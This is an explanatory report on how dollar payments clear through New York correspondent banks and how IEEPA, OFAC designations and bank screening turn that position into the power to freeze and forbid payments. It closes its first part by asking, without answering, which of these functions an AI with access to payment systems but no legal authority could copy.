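# How the United States turns dollar payments into coercive power, and which parts of that machinery an AI could copy

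## How dollar payments reach the United States and why position alone is not power

Economic sanctions are restrictions that a government places on trade, payments or property to punish or change conduct abroad. The United States relies on them heavily, and much of their force comes from the dollar. Companies in countries with no special tie to the United States quote prices in dollars, borrow dollars and pay one another in dollars. Most of the large payments among them pass through accounts at banks in the United States. Because the US government can give orders to those banks, its sanctions can affect people who have never set foot in the country and own nothing there.

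It is not obvious how the United States can reach dollar payments, because the banks are private, the systems that connect them run largely without human attention, and no official approves each transfer. Following a single payment from end to end helps explain it.

### One payment of $10 million

Suppose a steel importer in Thailand owes $10 million to a mill in Brazil. The importer banks in Bangkok and the mill banks in São Paulo. Neither the companies nor their banks are American.

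The importer tells its Bangkok bank to pay, and the bank deducts $10 million from the importer's dollar balance, first selling it the dollars for baht if necessary. So far nothing has left Thailand. A dollar balance in Bangkok is a claim on the Bangkok bank, and the São Paulo bank has little use for such a claim because it wants dollars where it can spend them.

Correspondent accounts, which one bank holds at another to make and receive payments, solve this problem. The Bangkok bank has one at a large New York bank, and the São Paulo bank has one at a different New York bank. They need these accounts because banks settle large dollar debts with each other, directly or indirectly, in accounts at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. According to the Federal Reserve's *Fedwire Funds Services*, its main transfer system is open only to depository institutions and certain other financial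 institutions that hold an account at a regional Reserve Bank. A foreign bank can get closer to this system by opening a branch in New York, but that branch, like the correspondent banks, is in the United States.

Next the Bangkok bank sends a payment order to its New York correspondent over SWIFT, a bank-owned cooperative based in Belgium that carries standardized messages between banks. SWIFT holds no accounts for them and moves no money. A customer payment message (MT 103, in the older of SWIFT's two formats) has fields for the amount, the payer, the payee and the payee's bank. Banks sometimes send two messages instead, one straight to São Paulo to announce the payment and a second, bank-to-bank message (MT 202) to ask New York to move the funds. Even if SWIFT delivers every message, the mill gets no money unless the New York bank acts.

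The New York correspondent checks the order, confirms that the Bangkok bank has the balance or the credit to cover it, and deducts $10 million from the Bangkok bank's account. It then has to pay the São Paulo bank's correspondent, which it can do through either of two systems.

The Federal Reserve owns Fedwire. According to the Federal Reserve, a bank sends a payment by instructing a Reserve Bank to debit its account and credit another participant's. Each payment settles separately and in full, and the Federal Reserve (2025) calls that settlement immediate, final and irrevocable. Payments are made in central bank money, a claim on the central bank itself, so the receiver runs no risk that its debtor will fail. Nobody can reverse a payment, so the receiver would have to send a new one to return the money.

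The other system, CHIPS (the Clearing House Interbank Payments System), is private and run by The Clearing House, a company owned by large banks. CHIPS reduces the cash banks need by setting payments off against each other. If the first New York bank has our $10 million to send to the second, and the second has $9 million to send to the first, CHIPS can release both payments at once and settle $19 million with $1 million of funding. According to The Clearing House (2026), this matching runs continuously through the day, and banks reuse funds as they come in. The saving grows with dozens of banks in the pool, and The Clearing House estimates that each $1 of funding settled about $26 of payments in 2025.

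The second New York bank then adds $10 million to the São Paulo bank's account and sends a confirmation message, and the São Paulo bank credits the mill. If both foreign banks had used the same correspondent, it would have made two entries in its own books, without using CHIPS or Fedwire.

| Step | Where it happens | What changes | Whose law governs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importer instructs its bank | Bangkok | A balance at the Bangkok bank | Thai law |
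| Bangkok bank sends the order | SWIFT | Nothing yet; a message travels | Belgian and EU law for SWIFT; US law for the bank that receives the order |
| Correspondent debits the Bangkok bank | New York | A balance at a US bank | US law |
| The two New York banks settle | CHIPS or Fedwire | Balances between US banks | US law |
| Second correspondent credits the São Paulo bank | New York | A balance at a US bank | US law |
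| São Paulo bank credits the mill | São Paulo | A balance at the São Paulo bank | Brazilian law |

US sanctions rules mostly bind "US persons". The term covers citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, companies organized under US law and their foreign branches, and anyone physically in the United States, including the New York branch of a foreign bank. A US person carries out every step in the middle of the table. The Thai and Brazilian banks are not US persons, but a foreign bank that causes its New York correspondent to break the rules can become liable itself.

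Some dollar payments don't go through New York. Two customers of the same Bangkok bank can pay each other dollars on that bank's books without anyone in the United States having to know. Hong Kong has its own dollar clearing system, which settles across the books of a commercial bank there. These arrangements work because people trust that they can turn an offshore dollar balance into one at a US bank whenever they want. But a $10 million payment between strangers on two continents ordinarily goes through New York.

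### How much passes through

In 2025 CHIPS settled an average of $2.014 trillion each business day in 632,419 payments, or about $3.2 million per payment, according to The Clearing House's *CHIPS Network Volume and Value Statistics* (2026). The daily average rose to $2.213 trillion from January to April 2026. Only 42 institutions take part directly, and more money now runs through fewer banks than in 2011, when 52 direct participants settled about $1.6 trillion a day.

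Fedwire is larger. The Federal Reserve's *Payment System and Reserve Bank Oversight* reports that it carried an average of $4.5 trillion a day in 2024, in roughly 210 million transfers over the year. In July 2025 Federal Reserve Financial Services, the Reserve Banks' payments arm, put the daily average at more than $4.7 trillion. Many of the transfers are modest. The Federal Reserve reports a median payment of about $18,000 in 2024, but some enormous payments raised the mean to $5.4 million.

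The two daily totals show the size of the hub, but adding them would not measure the world's dependence on American banks or the dollar's place in the world. Fedwire carries a large volume of domestic business as well as the dollar side of many cross-border transactions, and banks also use it to put money into CHIPS. Transfers between accounts at the same correspondent bank appear in neither total.

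The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank in Basel owned by central banks, surveys currency trading every three years. Its *OTC foreign exchange turnover in April 2025* (2025) found that the dollar was on one side of 89.2 percent of all trades, in a market that turned over $9.6 trillion a day. The euro came second with 28.9 percent; the shares of all currencies add up to 200 percent because each trade involves two. The figures are preliminary, and US tariff announcements made April 2025 unusually busy, but the dollar's share was almost as high three years earlier, at 88.4 percent. All ten of the most traded currency pairs include the dollar. Someone changing Thai baht into Brazilian reais will usually go through dollars.

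In the same survey, sales desks in the United Kingdom handled about 38 percent of turnover and desks in the United States about 19 percent. Britain's lead in trading does not give it comparable control over dollar settlement, because a dealer in London who sells dollars still has to deliver them, normally from an account that leads back to a US bank.

The dollar's share of payments is smaller, and it varies with which payments are counted. FXC Intelligence (2026), a company that gathers data on cross-border payments, reports from SWIFT's figures for June 2026 that the dollar made up 51 percent of global payments and the euro 22 percent. Trade Treasury Payments' *Offshore Renminbi (RMB) payment flows and clearing centres* (2026) gives 59.10 percent for the dollar and 13.92 percent for the euro from the same month's data. The figures almost certainly differ because the first pair includes payments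 within the euro area and the second excludes them. Swift's *RMB Tracker* (2025) reports both measures, and excluding those payments lowers the euro's share and raises every other currency's. Both measures count SWIFT messages by value, so they miss payments that banks arrange by other means. In trade finance, where banks guarantee or collect payment for shipments of goods, Swift's *Global Currency Tracker* (2026) puts the dollar's share at 82.50 percent in June 2026.

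### From position to coercion

The New York bank with the $10 million order in its queue could have stopped the payment. It knew who was paying whom, it controlled the account, and no one in Bangkok or São Paulo could have made the entry in its place. But it had no reason to, because banks earn fees by making payments, and a bank that turned away a solvent customer's lawful order might well have breached its contract. If it had refused, the Bangkok bank would have gone to a competitor, and the mill would have had its money a day or two late. Shutting a payer out of the dollar would require every correspondent to refuse, and to keep refusing while its rivals had an incentive to accept, which their position alone gives them no reason to do.

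In their 2019 article *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman built a general theory around this gap. They start from research showing that large networks tend to have a few hubs with far more connections than anything else. Global finance, supply chains and the internet all grew this way, mostly because private firms wanted efficiency. A state that controls a hub can use it against others in two ways. The panopticon effect is the power to gather information from what passes through the hub. For example, a correspondent bank handles payment orders that name the payer and payee, so a government that can demand those records learns who trades with whom. The chokepoint effect is the power to deny others the use of the network.

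The theory has two conditions. The state must have jurisdiction over the hub, meaning legal power over the firms that run it, and domestic institutions able to use that jurisdiction for the purpose in hand. Farrell and Newman illustrate the second condition by comparing finance with the internet. American companies run much of the internet's core, and American law lets the government obtain data from them, so the panopticon effect is available. But Farrell and Newman argue that the United States has no domestic institutions that would let it demand that those companies cut another country off, so it lacks the chokepoint effect there. In financial messaging, the United States can have both effects, but it needs its allies' agreement because SWIFT is a European company.

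Dollar accounts seem to meet the first condition better than messaging does, because the correspondent banks are in the United States and Washington can command them without an ally's consent. The article does not demonstrate this, since its two detailed histories cover financial messaging and the internet. It mentions dollar clearing only as an area where anecdotal evidence suggests similar processes. How well the theory fits the sanctions system has to be judged from the cases.

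Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whose work on interdependence shaped the liberal view of globalization, accept that the United States looks like a hub at first approximation. But they argue that there are several possible hubs, that dependence runs in both directions, and that lopsided networks should even out over time as others fill the gaps. The payment figures do not support the last point so far, since the dollar's share of currency trading rose slightly between 2022 and 2025. Their wider warning that a hub lasts only while people find it useful still has some force, and the hub's operators know it. When the Federal Reserve decided in 2025 to open Fedwire for a sixth day each week, starting in 2028 or 2029, it cited the dollar's role in global commerce, and some of the firms it had consulted worried about payment systems abroad that were already extending their hours.

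The United States can also penalize foreign banks for payments that never touch New York. Suppose the Thai importer bought from a supplier in Iran and paid in euros through banks in Asia, so that no US person handled the payment and no part of it took place on US territory. The United States could still threaten the Bangkok bank with sanctions for taking part, up to the loss of its dollar accounts. A threat to sanction foreigners for dealings that involve no US party or territory is called a secondary sanction. When Donald Trump took the United States out of the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, many of the penalties he restored applied to foreign firms that might have no presence in the United States. France's finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, objected that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet". Farrell and Newman argue that those sanctions carried weight largely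 because of America's importance in the financial network. A Bangkok bank that expects to need its New York account has a strong reason to refuse the Iranian business, even if no American court could order it to.

### Who does what

Several bodies share the work. The President declares a national emergency and issues orders under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), the main statute behind US sanctions. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the Treasury, runs the programs, keeps the lists of sanctioned people and companies, and grants exceptions. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), another Treasury bureau, administers the anti-money-laundering law and can act against foreign banks under it. The State Department guides the foreign policy and makes some designations, which are official additions to the lists. The Justice Department prosecutes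 willful violations. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* (2025) divides the Federal Reserve's duties into monetary policy, bank regulation, interbank payment systems and emergency lending. The Fed runs Fedwire and supervises many of the banks that use it. Private banks do most of the daily work, checking customers and payments against the lists and stopping what the rules forbid.

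### Access and authority

OFAC can make a payment unlawful, but the ledgers on which dollars move are operated by people at the banks, who have no such power over anyone else's payments. This report therefore distinguishes operational access from legal authority. Operational access is the technical ability to read, send, delay, stop or alter payments or the data that govern them, whether or not anyone has authorized it. Legal authority is the recognized power to change what others are obliged or permitted to do, for example by making a payment unlawful.

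In the worked example, an intruder in the New York bank's computers might delete the $10 million order, leaving the mill unpaid that day. But the importer would still owe the money, the Bangkok bank could resend the order through another correspondent, and everyone who noticed the problem would try to help the payment through. If OFAC designated the mill, every bank in the United States would immediately have a duty to stop the mill's payments. A bank that found one would have to freeze the money or reject the payment, even though its computers were working normally.

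The question about AI starts with a system that has extensive operational access to payment systems but no legal authority. Which functions of the sanctions system could it reproduce, and which depend on other people accepting a duty to obey?

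## The emergency statute that creates the power to freeze and forbid

When a New York bank refuses to move a sanctioned company's money, it is obeying an executive order issued under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) named the company under that order, and OFAC's regulations spell out what the order requires of banks. Most modern US sanctions programs, including those against Iran and Russia, are also based on IEEPA.

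### From a foreign threat to a rule for banks

Before using IEEPA's powers over foreign property, the President must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's security, foreign relations or economy that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The President must then declare a national emergency about that threat under the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Neither step needs a vote in Congress or a judge's approval. Presidents have found such threats in hostage-taking, terrorism, hacking, the work of the International Criminal Court and, in 2025, the trade deficit.

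An executive order usually comes next. In April 2021, for example, President Biden issued Executive Order 14024, which declared an emergency over the Russian government's harmful activities abroad and froze the American-held property of anyone who met its criteria, such as operating in Russia's defense or technology sector. The order left the Treasury and the State Department to decide who met those criteria, and it delegated the President's IEEPA powers to the Treasury Secretary. The Treasury's OFAC then issued regulations to define the order's terms and tell banks how to apply it.

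A President can determine that a threat exists, declare an emergency and impose a freeze in a single order, and so can turn a decision into a binding prohibition in a day.

### Sixty years from wartime law to IEEPA

In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, Presidents often met a crisis by acting without permission and hoping Congress would ratify their actions later. This changed during the First World War, according to *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, a history written for the Congressional Research Service (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2024). President Wilson asked for his powers in advance, and between 1916 and the end of 1917 Congress passed 22 statutes, including the Trading with the Enemy Act, that let him take control of private property.

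Section 5(b) of that act let the President "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" foreign exchange dealings and international transfers of credit, and demand the account books of anyone involved. In the 1930s Congress extended the act to peacetime emergencies and to transactions inside the United States. After 1945 the act became the main legal basis for Cold War sanctions. Presidents also used it to discourage gold hoarding, and the government relied on it in court to defend President Nixon's 1971 tariff on imports.

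In the 1970s, congressional committees discovered that the country had been in a state of emergency for more than forty years. Congress responded with two statutes. The National Emergencies Act required the President to review each emergency every year and gave Congress a way to end one. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), passed in 1977, gave the President a narrower version of the peacetime economic powers he had held under the Trading with the Enemy Act. That earlier act still supports the embargo of Cuba.

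### Section 1702, verb by verb

The powers are in section 1702, which OpenJurist's *50 U.S.C. § 1702* reproduces with its amendments. Its first paragraph, on banking, lets the President investigate, regulate or prohibit, the same three verbs as the 1917 law. These powers cover foreign exchange transactions, the import and export of currency and securities, and payments "between, by, through, or to any banking institution" in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The Thai importer's $10 million payment to the Brazilian mill is one of these payments when it reaches New York.

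The statute's next paragraph covers property of every kind and has a longer list of verbs. Congress didn't define these verbs, and they overlap, so the examples here illustrate their ordinary meaning. Each example concerns a foreign company's account at a New York bank.

| Verb | What the President can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Find out who has an interest in property and what they have done with it | The bank must produce the account's records |
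| Block during an investigation | Freeze property before reaching a conclusion | The bank must hold the balance while OFAC looks for the real owner |
| Regulate | Allow dealings on conditions | The company may withdraw money only to pay its lawyers |
| Direct, compel | Require someone to act | The bank must move the balance to another account |
| Nullify, void | Deprive a legal act of its effect | A creditor loses the hold on the account that a court gave it |
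| Prevent, prohibit | Forbid a dealing in advance | The bank must refuse the company's next payment order |

Eleven objects follow the nine verbs, among them "transfer", "withdrawal" and "importation". Justice Elena Kagan multiplied the two numbers to count 99 actions that a President can take against a foreign threat. She did this in her separate opinion in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court case that ended President Trump's emergency tariffs.

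IEEPA uses the word "block" only in connection with an investigation, and Congress added it in 2001, although presidents had been freezing property under the statute since 1979. An ordinary freeze must therefore rest on the statute's other powers, chiefly the power to prevent or prohibit any transfer or withdrawal of property, or any dealing in it.

The President can use these powers only if a foreign country or national has some interest in the property, and either the property or the person handling it is subject to US jurisdiction. The foreigner need not be an enemy or have done anything wrong. Foreign banks' correspondent accounts at US banks meet both conditions, so the statute gives the President power over the whole foreign side of the dollar system. The President decides how much of it to restrict in each executive order.

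Section 1702 also provides the legal part of what Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. The President may require any person to keep full records of a covered transaction and to report on it under oath before, during or after it takes place.

### Freezing and taking

Blocking property does not change who owns it. If OFAC blocks a company's $5 million deposit, the company still owns its claim on the bank. Without a license, however, it cannot withdraw the money, pledge it or give it away, and the bank cannot help it do so. The government does not take ownership of the money and cannot spend it.

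Confiscation, which the statute calls "vesting", transfers ownership of property to an agency or person the President chooses, to be used for the benefit of the United States. Congress left this power out of IEEPA in 1977 and added a restricted version in 2001. The President may confiscate property only during armed hostilities that involve the United States, or after another state or individual foreigners have attacked it, and only from foreigners who planned, authorized, aided or took part in the hostilities or attack. President George W. Bush used this power in March 2003, as the invasion of Iraq began, to take Iraqi government money that had been frozen in American banks since 1990. The United States was not itself fighting Russia after 2022, so the provision gave the President no clear power to take Russia's frozen reserves, and Congress passed a separate statute in 2024 to authorize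 it.

A freeze is useful partly because it stops short of confiscation. The government can offer to return the money, which gives the owner a reason to negotiate. The government can also wait, since the statute sets no deadline for returning or taking frozen property.

### Why a bank can safely obey

When the government freezes an account, it can punish the bank for paying the customer. But the customer can sue the bank for refusing to pay, because a deposit is a debt that the bank has promised to repay. Section 1702(a)(3) addresses the risk of such a lawsuit.

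Under the first, a person who complies with an order issued under the statute receives "a full acquittance and discharge for all purposes" of their obligation, to the extent that they complied. An acquittance is a release from a debt. Congress adapted the wording from the Trading with the Enemy Act, where it protected people who handed property to the United States, or paid it where the government directed, from having to deliver it again.

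The sentence is harder to apply to a freeze, because the bank still holds the money. The words "to the extent thereof" suggest that a bank that complies by withholding payment need not pay while the order stands, but owes the deposit again when the order ends. If the release went further, the bank could keep money that still belonged to its customer.

The second sentence protects people from liability "in any court" for anything they do or fail to do in good faith, relying on the statute or an order under it. This can cover a bank that makes a mistake.

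Suppose a New York bank holds $5 million for a foreign shipping company. OFAC designates the company on Monday. On Tuesday the company tells the bank to send the whole balance to a shipyard, which will charge the company $200,000 if the payment is late. The table follows the statute's wording.

| What the bank does | Without section 1702(a)(3) | With section 1702(a)(3) |
|---|---|---|
| It freezes the $5 million as the order requires | The company can sue for the deposit, interest and the $200,000 charge, and the bank must argue that the law forbade it to pay | The bank has a complete answer to the suit, but owes the $5 million when the freeze ends |
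| It later sends the $5 million to an account that the Treasury names | The company may demand its deposit again, which would cost the bank another $5 million | The transfer discharges the debt |
| It freezes the account of an unlisted company with a nearly identical name, by honest mistake | That company can sue for its losses from the delay | The bank owes no damages if it acted in good faith and relied on the order, but it must release the money |
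| It uses the order as a pretext to hold money that it knows the order doesn't cover | The customer can sue | The customer can still sue |

Even without the clause, the bank in the first row would have a good defense, because courts generally excuse people from promises that have become illegal to keep. But it would have to win that argument customer by customer, and the defense would be weaker where the bank had misread the order. A bank with only a few minutes to decide whether to stop a suspicious payment would have to weigh a penalty for letting it through against a lawsuit for stopping it. The clause removes most of the legal risk of stopping the payment, while IEEPA's civil and criminal penalties increase the risk of letting it through.

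This protection covers only compliance with orders issued under the statute. If an intruder locked the same $5 million account, the bank would still owe its customer the money on demand.

Congress also cannot bind foreign courts, so a bank with branches in several countries can comply with an American order and still lose a lawsuit for doing so. President Reagan froze Libyan assets in January 1986. The following year an English court ordered Bankers Trust, an American bank, to repay the Libyan Arab Foreign Bank's money, including about $131 million deposited at the London branch. English law governed that account, and the court decided that Bankers Trust could pay in London without doing anything in New York.

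### What the statute exempts, and what counts as property

Congress exempted four subjects from the President's emergency powers. The first is personal communication that transfers nothing of value, which includes a letter to Tehran but not a payment order. The second is donations of articles such as food, clothing and medicine to relieve suffering. The President can override this exemption, for example by finding that the donations would seriously impair the response to the emergency, and because its text refers to articles, it gives a charity no clear right to send money. The third is information and informational materials, and the fourth is ordinary travel, including living expenses abroad.

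The exemption for information has had the most visible effect. The first Trump administration tried to ban the video app TikTok under IEEPA, but federal courts stopped it because the statute forbids even indirect regulation of informational materials (Del Terzo 2026, *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*). Congress passed a law aimed at such apps in 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld it.

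Another limit is that the powers over property apply only to things that count as property. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court considered whether software that nobody controls qualifies. OFAC had sanctioned Tornado Cash, a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that hide which deposit funded which withdrawal by pooling users' cryptocurrency. North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen funds. Six other users sued. Some of the programs were immutable, meaning their developers had given up the ability to change or remove them, and they ran automatically for anyone who sent the right instructions.

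The court held that property must be something that can be owned, and that no one could own these programs because no one could stop others from using them. It also rejected the Treasury's alternative claims that the programs were contracts or services in which someone had an interest. It observed that the sanctions had not stopped the North Koreans from retrieving their assets, since the code kept running. The Treasury could still sanction the hackers and freeze cryptocurrency that belonged to them. It removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025.

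The decision binds federal courts in only three states and covers only the immutable programs. But it suggests that a freeze depends on having a keeper to order. The government freezes a bank account by giving its order to the bank that holds it. The immutable programs had no keeper, so an order could deter law-abiding users but could not make anyone close the pool.

### Two Supreme Court cases on the President's verbs

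The first big test of section 1702 came from the Iran hostage crisis. President Carter froze Iranian property in November 1979. Dames & Moore, an American engineering company with a claim of about $3.4 million for work in Iran, sued and obtained a court order that held Iranian bank assets as security. In January 1981 the United States agreed, in return for the hostages' release, to cancel such orders, transfer the frozen assets as the settlement required, and move American claims from US courts to an international tribunal.

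In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court found authority for the first two measures in IEEPA's text, because a President who can nullify and compel can cancel a creditor's hold on frozen property and order a bank to transfer it. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains that the Court found no power in the text to suspend the lawsuits but still allowed the suspension, reasoning that IEEPA reinforced the President's own constitutional powers and showed that Congress accepted broad executive action in this field.

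Forty-five years later, the government tried to use that case to defend tariffs. In 2025, President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and the trade deficit and imposed duties of at least 10 percent on imports from nearly every trading partner. The total rate on most Chinese goods at one point reached 145 percent. He relied on the power to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property.

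In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled, by six votes to three, that IEEPA does not let the President impose tariffs. The majority reasoned that tariffs are taxes and that the Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress. The government could not point to any statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. IEEPA also lets the President regulate exports, which the Constitution forbids anyone to tax, so reading "regulate" to include taxes would make part of the statute unconstitutional. The government argued that a President who may prohibit imports altogether must also be able to take the milder step of imposing a tariff. The majority answered that raising revenue is a different kind of act, however mild. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the three dissenters, argued that tariffs were a traditional way to regulate imports and that Congress knew this when it passed IEEPA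 in 1977, because a court had upheld Nixon's tariff under the same words two years earlier.

The tariff decision is more consistent with *Dames & Moore* than the majority suggested when it dismissed that case as "exceedingly narrow". Carter had some constitutional authority of his own to settle claims with a foreign state where the statute did not authorize it, but the government conceded that Trump had no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime.

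The ruling ended the President's power to impose tariffs under the statute but didn't change the power to freeze assets. *Supreme Court Strikes Down IEEPA Tariffs* (Cleary Trade Watch, 2026), an analysis by a law firm that advises on trade and sanctions, concludes that embargoes, blocking orders and asset freezes are likely to survive. The "secondary tariffs" that Trump threatened against countries buying certain goods from Russia and Venezuela probably won't. The opinion even strengthens the legal case for sanctions, because the majority gave blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as examples of what the statute's verbs allow. By the same reasoning, a President can forbid a whole class of dollar payments but almost certainly can't charge a fee on them.

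Three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress for measures of extraordinary economic or political importance, but that part of the opinion is not binding. Cleary Trade Watch still expects it to encourage challenges to other economic measures taken in the name of national security, but expects judges to remain deferential. Del Terzo notes that the three disagree about what the doctrine is. Justice Neil Gorsuch asks whether the President would have any power of his own without the statute, while Justice Amy Coney Barrett looks for the most natural reading of the statute in its context. An ordinary bank freeze should pass either test, given the plain words of section 1702 and the practice of every President since Carter. A new kind of financial measure that relied only on the word "regulate"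 would be at greater risk of being struck down.

### Whether Congress can still end an emergency

An emergency lapses unless the President renews it each year, but renewal has become so routine that some experts consider it a formality. Casey, Elsea and Rosen (2025), in an updated edition of the Congressional Research Service's history, count 77 national emergencies invoking IEEPA by September 1, 2025, of which 46 were still in force. In January 2024 the figures were 69 and 39. Such emergencies often last nearly a decade, and the one Carter declared over Iran in 1979 is in its fifth decade.

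The 1976 act originally let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each chamber and no presidential signature. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a case about deportation, the Supreme Court held that Congress must send any such decision overriding the executive to the President for signature or veto. Congress then amended the act to require a joint resolution, which the President can veto. With every member voting, ending an emergency against the President's wishes now takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, up from 218 and 51.

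Until 2023 Congress had never tried to terminate an IEEPA emergency. Some of the scholars Casey and colleagues cite conclude that IEEPA has become what it was supposed to replace, a source of broad and unchecked economic power. Others think it lets Presidents carry out quickly what Congress wants, a view supported by the laws Congress has repeatedly passed directing Presidents to impose sanctions under IEEPA. Those laws are better evidence of consent than the long failure to terminate an emergency, because termination takes two-thirds of both chambers and members who object have little reason to force a vote they expect to lose.

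Ilya Somin, a law professor who helped bring one of the tariff cases, sides with the critics. His *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (2026) urges Congress to start enacting limits. In its most recent major act, however, Congress approved a Russia sanctions bill in September 2026 that lets the President impose duties. *Congress Voted to Expand Presidential Tariff Power* (DeLuca, 2026) argues that Congress now shares responsibility for any duties imposed under it. The bill also did not guarantee pressure on Russia. Trump soon issued a waiver in Moscow's favor, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight of the Department*.

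## How a designation becomes a frozen account

A New York bank needs names to carry out an executive order, because it can't apply criteria such as belonging to a significant criminal organization to strangers whose payments pass through its systems for a few seconds. OFAC supplies those names through designations. Its main list is the List of Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons (SDN List), which has well over ten thousand entries. US persons must freeze any property of a listed person that they hold, and generally may not deal with that person.

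On October 14, 2025, OFAC designated 146 people and companies in the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate with investments in finance, real estate and entertainment. In *U.S. and U.K. Take Largest Action Ever Targeting Cybercriminal Networks*, the U.S. Treasury accuses the group's chairman, Chen Zhi, of running compounds where trafficked workers befriended people online and talked them into fake investments. Prince Holding Group, the parent company, has rejected the accusations. OFAC has since made several more rounds of designations, bringing its listings in the case to at least 229 by late November 2026.

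### Choosing a target and building the file

A designation starts in OFAC's Office of Global Targeting, which follows the same procedure for every sanctions program. *TFI’s Ukraine-/Russia-related Sanctions Program Complied With Requirements* (2024), a Treasury Office of Inspector General audit of decisions from 2017 and 2018, describes that procedure.

Before turning to the evidence, OFAC staff discuss possible targets with Treasury leaders and at meetings hosted by the National Security Council, where officials ask whether a designation would serve the government's aims and what unintended damage it might do. Staff summarize the candidates in a "target matrix", rate the likely impact of sanctions on each as low, moderate or high, and plan how to contain the side effects.

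An investigator then writes an evidentiary memorandum arguing that there is "reason to believe" the target meets the criteria in the executive order. This standard is much easier to meet than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The investigator can use both classified intelligence and newspaper reports as evidence.

The investigator's superiors and OFAC's lawyers review the file. It then usually goes to the Justice Department for legal review and to the State Department, while intelligence officials check that publication won't expose their secrets. The government may warn foreign governments shortly before the announcement, but it doesn't warn the target, who could empty an account in minutes. Finally, without involving a judge, the Director of OFAC, or in some cases the Treasury Secretary, approves the designation, and the Director signs a blocking memorandum.

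The auditors examined 81 decisions. OFAC designated the target in 44 of them and declined to in 25; the other 12 were reconsiderations of people already listed. The auditors found no evidence that OFAC had designated anyone without formal approval, but the records were incomplete. The signed blocking memorandum was missing from 14 of the 44 case files, and a section chief had not signed eight of the evidentiary memoranda. Officials said that people short of time had sometimes approved files orally or by email. The gaps matter because the government has to defend a designation from that file if the target sues. The audit predates the surge in Russian designations after 2022, so it can't show how well the procedure worked with a much heavier caseload.

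OFAC designated the Prince Group as a transnational criminal organization under an order that also covers anyone a blocked person owns or controls, anyone who acts for a blocked person and anyone who gives one material help. Each designation can therefore supply the grounds for another. OFAC designated Chen for acting on the group's behalf, and Grand Legend, a company building a resort on an island in Palau, because Chen owned or controlled it. It designated Rose Wang, a local hotel owner who had helped Grand Legend get the lease, for assisting that company. Then it designated Wang's bottled-water company because she owned or controlled it. The water company is four steps from the criminal organization, and the order doesn't limit the number of steps.

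### Publication and screening

OFAC announces a designation in a press release, adds the name to the SDN List and publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. American Banker's *US seizes $15 billion in huge bust of cybercriminal group* reported that the Prince Group sanctions took effect immediately. The Federal Register notice didn't appear until November 19, five weeks after the announcement.

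Banks therefore watch OFAC's website. OFAC posts the list as data files, and banks or their software suppliers load each change into screening programs. Each bank has to compare the new names with its existing customers, in case it already holds a listed person's money. It also has to check the names in each payment message against the list as the payment arrives.

Matching names is difficult because a Chinese or Arabic name can have several spellings in Latin letters, companies abbreviate theirs, and criminals use aliases. Screening programs therefore score how similar two names are and flag any pair that scores above a threshold the bank chooses.

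In an invented example, a bank handles 100,000 payments in a day, five of which involve listed people. With a strict threshold, its screening program flags 200 payments, including four of the five. With a looser one, it flags 2,000, including all five. To catch one more real match, the bank's staff have to examine and release another 1,799 innocent payments.

In November 2026 OFAC listed a Cambodian national named Zhao Hui. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, reports that he allegedly leased a scam center from the Prince Group and paid Chen for protection. Many people share his name. If a screening program stops a payment to a Zhao Hui in Shanghai, an analyst has to compare addresses, dates of birth and passport numbers to work out whether he is the listed man. OFAC publishes such details for this purpose. One Prince Group entry in the Federal Register (2025) gives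 passports from Cambodia, Vanuatu and Cyprus and four bitcoin addresses. But payment messages often leave out a person's date of birth, so the analyst may have to ask the sending bank for it while the payment waits. If the details don't match, the analyst's bank releases the money, though the man's next transfer may be stopped for the same reason. If the details are still close, the bank can ask OFAC.

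The bank has good reason to accept these delays because IEEPA excuses its honest mistakes, but OFAC can fine it for missing a match even if nobody at the bank knew about it.

### Freezing the money or sending it back

When the match is real, the bank has to decide whether to block the payment or reject it. Suppose that on the afternoon of October 14 a company in Singapore sent $2 million to one of the newly listed Prince Group companies, and the order reached the Singapore bank's correspondent in New York. The correspondent could neither make the payment nor return the money, because a blocked company had an interest in it. It had to debit the Singapore bank's account and put the $2 million in a separate blocked account that earned interest at a commercially reasonable rate. The sender lost the use of its money even though it wasn't on any sanctions list. It could recover the money only if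 OFAC granted a license or lifted the sanctions.

A bank rejects a payment when the rules forbid it but no blocked person has an interest in it. Suppose a Thai company pays a Brazilian company $2 million for machine parts, which the Thai company will resell to a private factory in Iran, and none of the three is on a sanctions list. The embargo on Iran forbids the New York bank to help with the sale, but there is nothing to freeze, so the bank refuses the order and the Thai company keeps its money. A bank that rejects a payment it should have blocked still breaks the rules, because it has sent a blocked person's money back out of US reach.

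In both cases the bank must report to OFAC within ten business days. For an account frozen on October 14, 2025, the deadline was October 28. The report on frozen property describes the property and gives its owner, value and location. Every September, holders must also send OFAC a list of the frozen property they held at the end of June. Since September 2025, OFAC has had a form for reporting that frozen property has been released or moved, according to PolicyRisk's *Treasury's OFAC Goes Digital* (2026). OFAC learns from these reports where the money is and who tried to pay whom, which is a small example of Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect.

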